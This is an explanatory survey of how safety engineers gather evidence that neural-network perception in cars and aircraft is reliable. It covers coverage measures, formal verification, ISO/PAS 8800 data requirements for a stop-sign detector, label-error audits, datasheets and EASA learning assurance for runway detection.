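# Evidence for the reliability of learned perception in safety-critical vehicles

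## Why code inspection does not carry over to learned perception

Cars with driver assistance, robotaxis and some aircraft have a perception system, which turns signals from cameras, radar and other sensors into a list of objects with their classes, positions and motion. An automatic brake depends on that list to stop for a pedestrian, as does a landing aid to line up with a runway. Developers increasingly build perception systems from neural networks. A neural network is a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from numbers (weights) fitted to data rather than from written rules. The data are labelled examples, such as street photographs in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. Developers fit the weights to some of the examples, the training data, and hold back others, the test data, to measure the finished network's performance.

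Perception errors can kill people, and those that remain after development mostly occur in rare situations, such as when a pedestrian is half hidden in an odd pose, in light that neither the training data nor the test data contain. Safety engineers have not settled whether a developer can show in advance that such accidental errors are rare enough. They have a long-established method for ordinary software, code inspection, but it depends on features of written code that a neural network lacks.

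### How engineers assure ordinary software

Civil aviation has the most explicit version of the method. Developers of airborne software in the United States usually seek approval under DO-178B or its successor, DO-178C. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes the process. Engineers write a finite list of checkable requirements. They refine these into more detailed requirements and then into code, and reviewers look for errors at each step. Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code, and record which tests correspond to each requirement. Finally, they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests ran.

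Three lines of code show what the measure catches:

```
brake = False
if obstacle_distance < 20:
    brake = True
```

A single test with an obstacle at 10 metres runs all three lines, so statement coverage is 100 per cent, even though the case where the condition is false is never tested. Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, requires a second test for that case, say at 50 metres. If the programmer had typed 200 instead of 20, only the second test would reveal the mistake.

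Testing a condition as both true and false is not enough when it has several parts. Suppose the car should brake if the obstacle is near or if the driver presses the pedal. Two tests can make the whole condition true and then false without the pedal ever affecting the result. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) therefore requires tests showing that each part can change the outcome by itself. For *n* parts this takes at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and her co-authors cite a survey of five avionics units in which two expressions had 36 parts or more. Testing every combination of 36 parts would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second. DO-178B requires MC/DC only for level A software, the most critical, and accepts weaker coverage below that. DO-178C keeps the same three coverage measures, according to Chen. NASA lists the car standard ISO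 26262 among those that call for MC/DC at their highest level.

Test coverage is useful evidence because it is tied to the requirements, though it does not measure quality directly. In DO-178B, a test "exercises" a piece of code only if someone compared the code's behaviour with the requirement behind it. If no test has run a piece of code, then either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains a function that nobody asked for.

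### What a reviewer finds inside a neural network

A neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The program that runs the network is a short set of loops around this arithmetic. A competent reviewer can confirm that the program is correct, and processing almost any single image runs nearly every line of it. Full code coverage is therefore easy to achieve and gives almost no evidence that the network perceives reliably.

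The behaviour of a learned perception model lies in its weights. VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million parameters, nearly all of them weights, and none has an explanatory comment or traces to a requirement. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that established software methods still suit the platforms that train and run a model, but are poor at finding errors that come from the limits of the trained model itself.

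Learned perception also lacks complete requirements to inspect the code against. Engineers can fully define "obstacle closer than 20 metres", but nobody has fully defined how a pedestrian looks in an image, covering wheelchairs, umbrellas, costumes and people bending over a pram. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, observe that developers choose machine learning for exactly this reason, because it infers the function from examples when no one can write it down. Their own requirements for a pedestrian detector set limits on measured error and leave the definition of "pedestrian" to whoever labelled the data. The detector must find people above a certain size in pixels, and people who are hidden up to a certain percentage. It must also stay below set rates of missed people and false alarms, and place its boxes within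 a set number of pixels.

### The basic measures of detection

Since requirements on learned perception take the form of error rates, the definitions of those rates matter. Suppose that a test set contains four pedestrians, A to D, and that the detector reports five boxes, each with a confidence score. Sorted by confidence, the results are:

| Confidence | What the box contains | Detection rate so far | Precision so far |
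|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian A | 1/4 | 1/1 |
| 0.90 | pedestrian B | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 0.70 | a road sign | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | pedestrian C | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | a shadow | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The detection rate, known as recall in machine learning, is the share of real objects that the system finds. Here it is 75 per cent, because the system misses pedestrian D. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, here 60 per cent. Raising one tends to lower the other. If the developer discards every box with a confidence below 0.8, precision rises to 100 per cent and the detection rate drops to 50 per cent.

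A predicted box also has to be in the right place. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by their combined area. If pedestrian C's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right, the shared area is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, the combined area is 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. At the common threshold of 0.5, C counts as detected. At a threshold of 0.7, the same box becomes a false positive, C counts as missed, and the detection rate falls to 50 per cent although the detector has not changed.

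Average precision condenses the table into one number. It takes the precision at each row where the detector finds a new pedestrian, counts zero for anyone never found, and averages over all the real pedestrians: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all object classes. If the detector scores 0.90 on cars, its mAP over the two classes is about 0.79. A developer could raise the mAP by improving car detection alone, and the detector would still miss pedestrian D.

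### Neuron coverage

A neuron that outputs zero for negative sums is either off or on, which looks a little like a branch in a program. *DeepXplore* (2017) used this resemblance to define neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) includes a toy network of six neurons, where coverage is 67 per cent at a threshold of 0 (four neurons) and 17 per cent at a threshold of 0.75 (one neuron). Neuron coverage is attractive because, unlike code coverage, it does not jump to 100 per cent at once. In *DeepXplore*, a full test set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent on three networks.

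To test whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites designed to increase coverage in eight networks, two of which steer a car from camera images. Of 64 results, 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. The defects were adversarial images, which an algorithm had successfully altered to fool the network, so the results are weak evidence about accidents. They do weaken the early case for neuron coverage, much of which also rested on adversarial images. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier studies found faults by searching for such images, and that high coverage contributed little.

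Ordinary errors are more relevant here. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. Retraining results supported this way of counting. After retraining on most of one cluster, two networks correctly classified on average 67 and 69 per cent of the rest of that cluster, but only 28 and 30 per cent of the other clusters. The paper then compared coverage with the number of faults in 60 random test sets at each of five sizes. On four small networks, 2 of the 20 correlations for plain neuron coverage were statistically significant, and both were below 0.3. A measure of how varied the images are, which does not require inspecting the tested network's neurons, did somewhat better, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39.

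Refined coverage measures have given broadly similar results. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried a neural version of MC/DC on 200 test sets and found a correlation of −0.54 between coverage and the share of error-revealing inputs, which were again adversarial. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports no significant link between coverage based on neuron outputs and misclassification of natural inputs. It rates "surprise coverage", which compares the neuron activity on a test image with the activity on the training data, more favorably. In the clustering experiment, though, hardly any of the correlations for surprise coverage were significant.

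Some newer measures also lack properties that make code coverage usable as a stopping rule. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading one that uses the variance of neuron outputs. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two more, at +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors chose to ignore any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell from the score when to stop testing.

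*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a deeper problem, which better statistics would not fix. A network learns its features from its training data, so high neuron coverage may mean only that the test data share the training data's biases. If the training data contain no one in a wheelchair, the network may have no neurons for wheelchairs, and neuron coverage would not reveal the gap. Structural coverage cannot reveal missing functions in ordinary software either, but there engineers find them by checking the software against its list of requirements.

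Inspection can still reveal particular weaknesses. Burton and colleagues masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 street images and watched groups of neurons they had identified as sensitive to the lower body. The ten groups they list were active in 80 to 85 per cent of cases before the masking and in 5 to 25 per cent after it. This warns a developer that the network may miss people standing behind parked cars, but finding the weakness required suspecting beforehand that legs mattered.

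### Formal verification of small changes

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. The engineer picks one image and a small bound ε, and a program tries to prove that the output stays acceptable for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. One common technique gives each pixel an interval and calculates, layer by layer, an interval containing every value that each neuron can reach. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The last layer gives an interval for each edge of the predicted box. If every box within those intervals overlaps the true one sufficiently, the proof covers all the altered images. The intervals are usually wider than the range the neurons can actually reach, so a failed proof does not show that the network is unstable.

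Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, applied this idea to runway detection at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Their network had only three convolutional layers, and their 40 images were synthetic views of one airport, Reykjavík, in clear weather. With their best method, they proved that the predicted box would keep an IoU of at least 0.5 for 97.2 per cent of the boxes at a noise bound of 0.0004, 75.0 per cent at 0.0006 and 27.8 per cent at 0.0008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the largest of these bounds is about a fifth of the smallest brightness step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

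Verifiers have since improved, and the yearly competition for them now includes VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that verification "remains an open problem". Object detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because they output many boxes at once. The competition's version of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, has a much smaller core than the original and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification does not yet apply to large detection models and datasets.

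Faster methods may well overcome the limit on size, but they would not settle what to prove. When a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by a tenth of the full range or more, over a hundred times the largest bound in the runway experiment. A proof about one photograph therefore does not cover the next photograph of the same street, let alone one of another street. A safety engineer wants a proof that covers every image showing a pedestrian, but stating it would require a definition of that set of images, which is the same specification that was missing before.

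One way round the problem is to describe scenes by a few meaningful numbers. In another competition benchmark, a second network generates camera images of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then check the estimated distance over a range of scenes instead of a range of pixel noise. The guarantee covers the images that the generator can produce, but only measurement can establish how closely those images resemble real roads.

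### Evidence from outside the network

Developers therefore rely on other kinds of evidence. They document the training data to show which situations the network has learned from, and they record the training process so that others can check how the weights were produced. They also report results on test data, count miles driven, and simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to test on the road.

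A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) takes this definition, paraphrased here, from Bishop and Bloomfield (1998). For a vehicle, the environment is the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. The argument starts from a broad claim, for example that a car brakes for pedestrians on dry city streets, and divides it into narrower claims until each is supported directly by evidence such as a test report.

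The hard step is inferring how a system will perform on the road from its test results. In Burton and colleagues' formulation, if the score on a sample of inputs meets some target, then the system behaves correctly with a required probability on all inputs within the stated assumptions. This holds only if the sample is both representative and able to expose faults. A representative sample of normal traffic can fail to expose faults because it contains very few of the rare cases that matter. Burton adds that no one can fully describe how often each situation occurs on real roads, so any failure rate is an approximation.

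Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of road vehicle safety. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions caused by random hardware faults or by design mistakes in hardware or software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function is inadequate for the situation or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components and sets out a safety lifecycle, from model choice and data specification to final testing, that produces evidence for the safety argument. If a network runs exactly as programmed but misses a pedestrian, the failure falls mainly under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

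Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) point out in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify the safety requirements an AI component must meet. They worked on a German project that built an example safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. The project listed the known ways AI can undermine safety and tried to show that each was under control. The team found suitable methods for many of them, such as inaccurate labels, but could not show that unreliability in rare cases was under control. That would have required a way to identify the rare cases within the ODD beforehand and a monitor that reliably flags inputs unlike the training data while the train is running.

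## Documenting the data: a stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 have to write their own safety requirements. In January 2025 BSI, the British national standards body, published a worked example by Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a camera-based stop-sign detector from the hazard on the road to the choice of training images. The detector is only an illustration, and the document covers one pass through a process that a manufacturer would repeat many times. The example includes actual numbers, so a reader can check whether each step follows from the one before.

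### From missed signs to a model requirement

The main hazard is a car that drives past a stop sign. Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Dividing by the number of signs that the car will meet over that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames (single images) as the car approaches, so the software has many chances to see each sign. Taking into account the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections the car needs before it reacts, Hawkins arrives at three requirements, though he does not show the arithmetic:

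- The detector must find stop signs on the car's planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none, apparently in more than 99 per cent of frames (the wording is ambiguous).
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would still produce a phantom stop sign about every three seconds. The car therefore has to detect a sign in several frames before it brakes.

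Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. He says that developers must justify this threshold, but an example suggests that this would be hard. Suppose that 100 frames contain one stop sign each, and the detector finds 90 of them with well-placed boxes and reports nothing else. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, but its detection rate is 90 per cent, below the required 95 per cent. A threshold of 0.95 would guarantee the required detection rate only if the car kept every box, however low its confidence score.

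Average precision is even less informative about the 1.2 metres. On a camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 50-degree field of view, a 75-centimetre sign at 80 metres is about 13 pixels wide. Moving the sign 1.2 metres further away shrinks it by 0.2 pixels, which is far too little to detect with any usual overlap threshold. The car would have to get the distance from another source, such as a map or a second sensor.

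The model must also meet a robustness requirement of 0.90 across a table of conditions: four levels of rain and four of fog, no glare or glare at three angles, three levels of ambient light, signs that are 0, 10 or 50 per cent hidden, and signs with no, minor or severe damage.

### Five requirements on the data

The data clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 require developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets, from collection to maintenance. Developers must analyse how gaps in the data could cause the component to violate a safety requirement, and specify measures against those gaps. They must also be able to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement.

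Hawkins, who also co-wrote the AMLAS method for machine-learning safety cases, groups his data requirements under four criteria. Relevance means the data match the vehicle and the roads it will use. Accuracy concerns the labels, balance concerns the number of examples of each class, and completeness concerns how well the data cover the listed conditions.

| Criterion | Requirement | How the example checks it |
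|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the vehicle's own camera | The collecting camera was a different one, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Developers removed German signs that the UK does not use |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, including hidden parts | Labellers had training, and reviewers checked random samples of boxes |
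| Balance | Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | Developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Samples exist for each viable combination of listed conditions | Heavy rain was too rare, so developers added synthetic images |

The dataset contains about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 sign classes. Removing the German signs that do not apply in Britain leaves only relevant images, but British signs that Germany lacks are still missing, so the balance requirement remains unmet for those signs. Merging the wildlife warnings evens out the counts by changing the list of classes, which is harmless for a stop-sign detector. Neither step shows whether the stop-sign class contains enough faded, tilted or half-hidden examples.

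Hawkins does not name the dataset, but its size and origin match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 51,839 images in 43 classes according to *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026). In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) describe the benchmark's 39,209 training images as 1,307 series, each showing one physical sign in 29 or 30 frames as a car approaches. The benchmark's training set therefore has about 30 times as many images as physical signs.

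Hawkins sets aside 20 per cent of the images in each class for internal testing. If developers choose those images at random, nearly every test image will closely resemble images in the training data, and the network can score well by recognising signs it has already seen. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a common violation of independence, one of nine dataset properties it takes from ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins's four criteria do not include independence. Groß and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning whole series to either training or testing. Hawkins does have people outside the development team create the data for the final check, which helps if they also use different signs.

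The five requirements also leave out some data that influenced the model. To save time, the developers in the example start from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck. Hawkins argues that the driving scenes are similar enough, but none of the checks in the table applies to the images that network was trained on.

### Counting frames or counting signs

Hawkins starts from the probability of missing a sign but ends with a requirement measured in frames. If 100 stop signs are each visible in the same number of frames, a detector that sees 95 of them in every frame and never sees the other 5 meets the 95 per cent requirement. So does a detector that misses one frame in twenty at random. A car with the second detector will stop at almost every sign, but a car with the first will drive past the 5 signs it never detects.

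The size of the difference depends on how many frames the car uses. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports. It looks at 12 images in a row and confirms a sign when enough of them contain a detection. Suppose the car does the same and needs 7 detections out of 12, so that it overlooks a sign if the detector misses 6 or more frames. If misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely, the probability of overlooking a sign is

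Σ C(12, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 12, which is about 0.000011.

That is 1 sign in 90,000. The table compares this with detectors that miss some signs in every frame, and assumes the car encounters one stop sign every 5 miles.

| Pattern of misses | Frames missed | Signs overlooked | Miles per overlooked sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses independent | 5% | 1 in 90,000 | 450,000 |
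| 1 sign in 1,000 invisible, other misses independent | 5% | about 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 sign in 100 invisible, other misses independent | 5% | about 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 5 signs in 100 invisible, no other misses | 5% | 1 in 20 | 100 |

Detectors with the same frame score can produce results that differ by a factor of 4,500. If even one sign in a thousand is invisible to the detector, its performance on the others hardly affects the total failure rate. Pai halves the aircraft system's target to 2 failures in 10,000 because an average flight passes two such signs. A detector whose misses are independent would meet that target by a wide margin, but one that can't see 5 signs in 100 would fail 250 times as often as the target allows.

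Real misses are probably a mixture of isolated and persistent ones, and there is good reason to expect many to persist. A sign behind a branch in one frame is usually still behind it a thirtieth of a second later. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detection depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings that do not change from frame to frame. Isolated misses also occur, and *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) is about objects that a detector finds in every frame but one. Groß and colleagues write that engineers should usually expect errors to depend on each other, although methods for combining frames often assume they are independent. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), for instance, assumes this when it calculates how many frames a system needs to detect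 a person.

A requirement can avoid the assumption by setting a limit for each object. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, allow the detector to miss any given pedestrian in at most 1 in 5 frames. This is more lenient on any single frame than requiring 95 per cent, but a detector that always misses a particular pedestrian violates it. They could not test their detector against the rule because they lacked the software to process whole sequences. Another option is to keep the frame-based figure and state how it relates to dangerous sequences. *The missing link* (2021) calls for an explicit formula relating the two, which can vary with the conditions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this approach to a stopped car ahead, which the tracking software drops after 9 consecutive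 misses; 5 more lead to a crash. At a miss rate of 5 per cent, 14 independent misses in a row would practically never happen, so almost all of the risk comes from misses with a common cause.

Testing for persistent misses requires many different signs, and extra frames of the same signs add little. If the German benchmark's 1,307 training series were spread evenly over its 43 classes, they would include about 30 physical stop signs. A detector that consistently misses 5 per cent of stop signs would have a 21 per cent chance (0.95³⁰) of detecting all 30, and so of achieving a perfect result on some 900 images.

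### Conditions that nobody listed

To meet the completeness requirement, the dataset must cover every viable combination of the conditions in the table. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though not all are viable, since strong glare and thick fog seldom occur together. If the 52,000 images were spread evenly over all 1,728, each combination would have about 30 images for all 43 classes together, or less than one stop sign on average. Hawkins reports a shortage only of heavy rain. Collecting enough images of each condition is easier than collecting enough of every combination, but the dangerous cases are often combinations.

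Developers fill such gaps with altered or artificial images. In the example, they use simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, then inspect random samples. Photographs of damaged signs are also hard to find. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) reports that few datasets record the condition of signs and that most work on the subject relies on image alteration alone. In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) rate simulation and generative AI well for control and cost, but below real driving data for accuracy and coverage of rare events. They base these ratings on their own judgement rather than on measurements. They reason that artificial data are modelled on real data, so an effect nobody has recorded is unlikely to appear in them.

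Snow is missing from Hawkins's table. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a stop-sign recogniser on the German benchmark with and without synthetic snow. The recogniser missed 3.33 per cent of stop signs in the original images, which would satisfy a 95 per cent requirement, and 32.6 per cent in the images with snow. The second figure may not hold for real snow, but the experiment shows that a recogniser can score well on the conditions in a dataset and poorly in an ordinary kind of weather that the dataset lacks.

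Results for listed conditions support a prediction about an unlisted condition only if both change the image in similar ways. Light snow reduces contrast much as haze does, but flakes that stick to a sign also cover its letters and edges. No table can include every such effect. Sahu and Carlan therefore added a monitor, a form of out-of-distribution detector, that rejects images which produce unfamiliar patterns of neuron activity. Among the snowy images it let through, the miss rate fell to 7.9 per cent. That is still more than twice the original rate, and the car needs another way to handle the images the monitor rejects.

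Writing the requirements down does help people notice gaps. When Gauerhof and colleagues compared a public dataset of pedestrian crossings with their requirements for a British car, they found no pelican crossings (a British type with traffic lights), no fog, no one running and no one with an umbrella. They concluded that the dataset was insufficient. But their requirement asked only for "a sufficient range" of pedestrians, so the reviewers had to think of umbrellas themselves, and any omission they didn't think of would have passed.

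Hawkins's final tests go beyond the training conditions by adding images at the extremes of each range and combinations that experts consider hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The testers also increase artificial haze step by step to find where the model fails. The chosen model keeps its average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The stated aim was to show that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but Hawkins gives no result for human drivers and does not convert 0.5 into a visibility in metres. A developer could not tell from this number how thick fog must be before the car should stop driving itself. Hawkins does say that test findings may lead engineers to limit the system to a certain level of fog.

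### Errors in the labels

All these scores compare the detector's output with human labels. If labellers overlook a sign, missing it does not lower the detector's score, and finding it counts as a false positive. Suppose there are 1,000 signs in the test images and labellers overlook the 50 hardest. The detector finds 912 of the 950 labelled signs and 10 of the others. Its measured detection rate is 96 per cent but its true rate is 92.2 per cent, so it would wrongly pass a 95 per cent requirement.

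Audits have found that overlooked objects are common in public driving data. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a check of a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft that a leading commercial vendor had labelled. The researchers' software compares the labels with a trained detector's output and ranks unlabelled objects that the detector follows consistently and that have a plausible size and speed. People then check the highest-ranked candidates. The researchers found errors in 32 of the 46 scenes in Lyft's validation set, and some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving within 20 metres of the recording car. They also searched one 15-second scene of their own data exhaustively and found 24 unlabelled objects. The software had ranked 18 of these among its top candidates, so people checking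 only those candidates would have missed the other six.

More recent audits do not rely on a detector to suggest candidates. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had several annotators mark every person in KITTI, a widely used set of German street scenes. At least 11 others then judged whether each box contained a pedestrian. At least 18 per cent of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Even the best automatic tools for finding label errors missed up to 66 per cent of them.

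The same group extended the work to four datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). Experts searched 600 images from KITTI and 500 from Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. The original labels lacked 41.5 per cent of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1 per cent in Cityscapes, but the KITTI figure includes regions that the original labellers had deliberately marked as "don't care". When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed, the missing boxes came to 2.4 per cent of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6 per cent in Cityscapes. Most of the overlooked objects were therefore small or ambiguous. Such omissions still matter for a requirement that starts at 80 metres, where a stop sign may be 13 pixels wide.

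The choice of labels can change a score greatly. One detector trained on KITTI's original labels scored 74.7 per cent average precision against those labels and 26.7 per cent against the new ones. On Cityscapes, the same type of detector's score rose from 38.1 to 44.4 per cent. The ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same, so old labels may be good enough for choosing between models, but a safety requirement such as "at least 0.90" depends on the absolute score.

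Labels can also be in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) examines datasets in which labellers fit three-dimensional boxes to measurements from a laser scanner. A scan takes about a tenth of a second, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres. Labellers had often fitted a box to points measured at one moment but given it the timestamp of another. The researchers reconstructed each object's path over many scans and found boxes up to 2.5 metres from the correct position. Stop signs do not move, but Gauerhof and colleagues want pedestrians located to within 50 centimetres, and labels with errors like these could not confirm that level of accuracy for fast-moving objects.

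Signs may be easier to label than whole street scenes. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) reports that its own check found only 0.89 per cent of signs, 212 in all, without a label. The dataset's labellers began with automatically generated boxes and could ignore signs less than 10 pixels across. In contrast, GLARE, a dataset of signs in sun glare, labels only one sign per image even where several are visible, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). A developer who reused GLARE to train or test a detector would treat the other signs as background.

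Compared with these audits, the accuracy check in Hawkins's example looks weak. Reviewers who inspect a random sample of boxes can find badly drawn ones, but they have to search whole images to find missing ones. Hawkins's requirement also sets no upper limit on the size of a box, so a box around the entire image would comply. Gauerhof and colleagues require a correct label for every pedestrian and boxes no more than 10 per cent larger than necessary, which would address both problems. But they could not tell whether the public dataset they used met these requirements, because its makers had published little about how they drew and checked the boxes.

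### What a datasheet adds

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every dataset should have a datasheet to supply such missing information. They took the idea from electronics, where a component's datasheet lists its characteristics and recommended uses. A dataset's makers answer questions about why they created the data, what the data contain, how they collected and labelled them, which uses are suitable, and who will maintain them. Some questions cover known errors, relationships between individual examples and recommended ways to split the data.

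The answers for the stop-sign detector would give a reviewer facts that the five checks do not cover, including that the images come in series of 30 and that a random split would put the same sign in both training and test data. The datasheet would also state the number of physical stop signs, the smallest sign that labellers had to mark, and whether anyone had searched for missing labels. A datasheet for the truck's images would describe the data used to train the borrowed weights.

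Datasheets also help with two of the limits on data that Reis and colleagues take from ISO/PAS 8800. Data become outdated as new kinds of vehicles and road users appear, and data collected for one vehicle may not suit another with different sensors. Later users can judge both problems from the recorded dates, places and camera settings. The remaining limit, bias from too little variety, is harder to document because a dataset's makers can describe only the kinds of variety they thought to record.

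A datasheet can record that a dataset contains 30 stop signs, but it includes no criterion for whether 30 are enough, and developers usually write datasheets about their own work. The data clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 address the lack of a criterion by requiring developers to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. For the stop-sign detector, developers would have to derive the number of different signs from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins's example does not do.

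## Training records: runway detection for aircraft

A datasheet describes the images but not how developers used them. Two teams can train on the same images and produce networks that behave differently, because they chose different settings or kept a different candidate network. Aviation regulators have therefore begun to ask for evidence about the training itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance. Developers plan, control and document every step from data collection to the installed network, so that they can justify a claim about the network's performance on new images.

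EASA worked out the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, using a camera system that finds runways as the example. EASA described their joint report of March 2020 as a first major step towards defining the idea. Daedalean then spent a year taking the system through the process with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. The system was still in development and nobody was applying for approval, so the evidence has gaps that a real application would have to fill.

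The system guides small aircraft towards a paved runway in daylight, from 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) away to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres). A camera takes six images a second. One network finds the runways in each image. A second network examines a small crop around the selected runway and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, including the vanishing point, where the two long edges would meet if extended. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's true width, which comes from a database. A filter smooths the result over time.

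### The W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second V for the training, which turns the drawing into a W. The steps are:

1. Engineers write requirements for the network, including the conditions in which it must work. Daedalean's set ranges for distance, approach angle, brightness, contrast and sharpness.
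2. Developers collect and label images and divide them into training data, tuning data for comparing candidate networks (the "validation set" of machine-learning papers) and test data. Ideally a separate team builds the test data from the requirements.
3. Before training, developers choose the error measures, the targets, the network designs they will consider, and the training software and hardware.
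4. They train a candidate, measure it on the tuning data, change something and repeat until a candidate meets the targets.
5. They run the chosen network on the test data, look for systematic errors and estimate its performance on new images.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which may involve rounding its weights or removing some of them.
7. They repeat the measurements on the converted network and check its speed, its memory use and its interaction with the conventional software.
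8. Reviewers confirm that nobody used the test data during training and that the data match the requirements.
9. Engineers test the complete component against the requirements from the first step.

The sixth and seventh steps exist because the network that flies differs slightly from the one developers trained. Daedalean did not need to round or remove any weights, but it flew the network on a graphics processor (GPU), a kind of chip that is hard to certify. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) analyzes the obstacles to meeting avionics hardware guidance with such chips.

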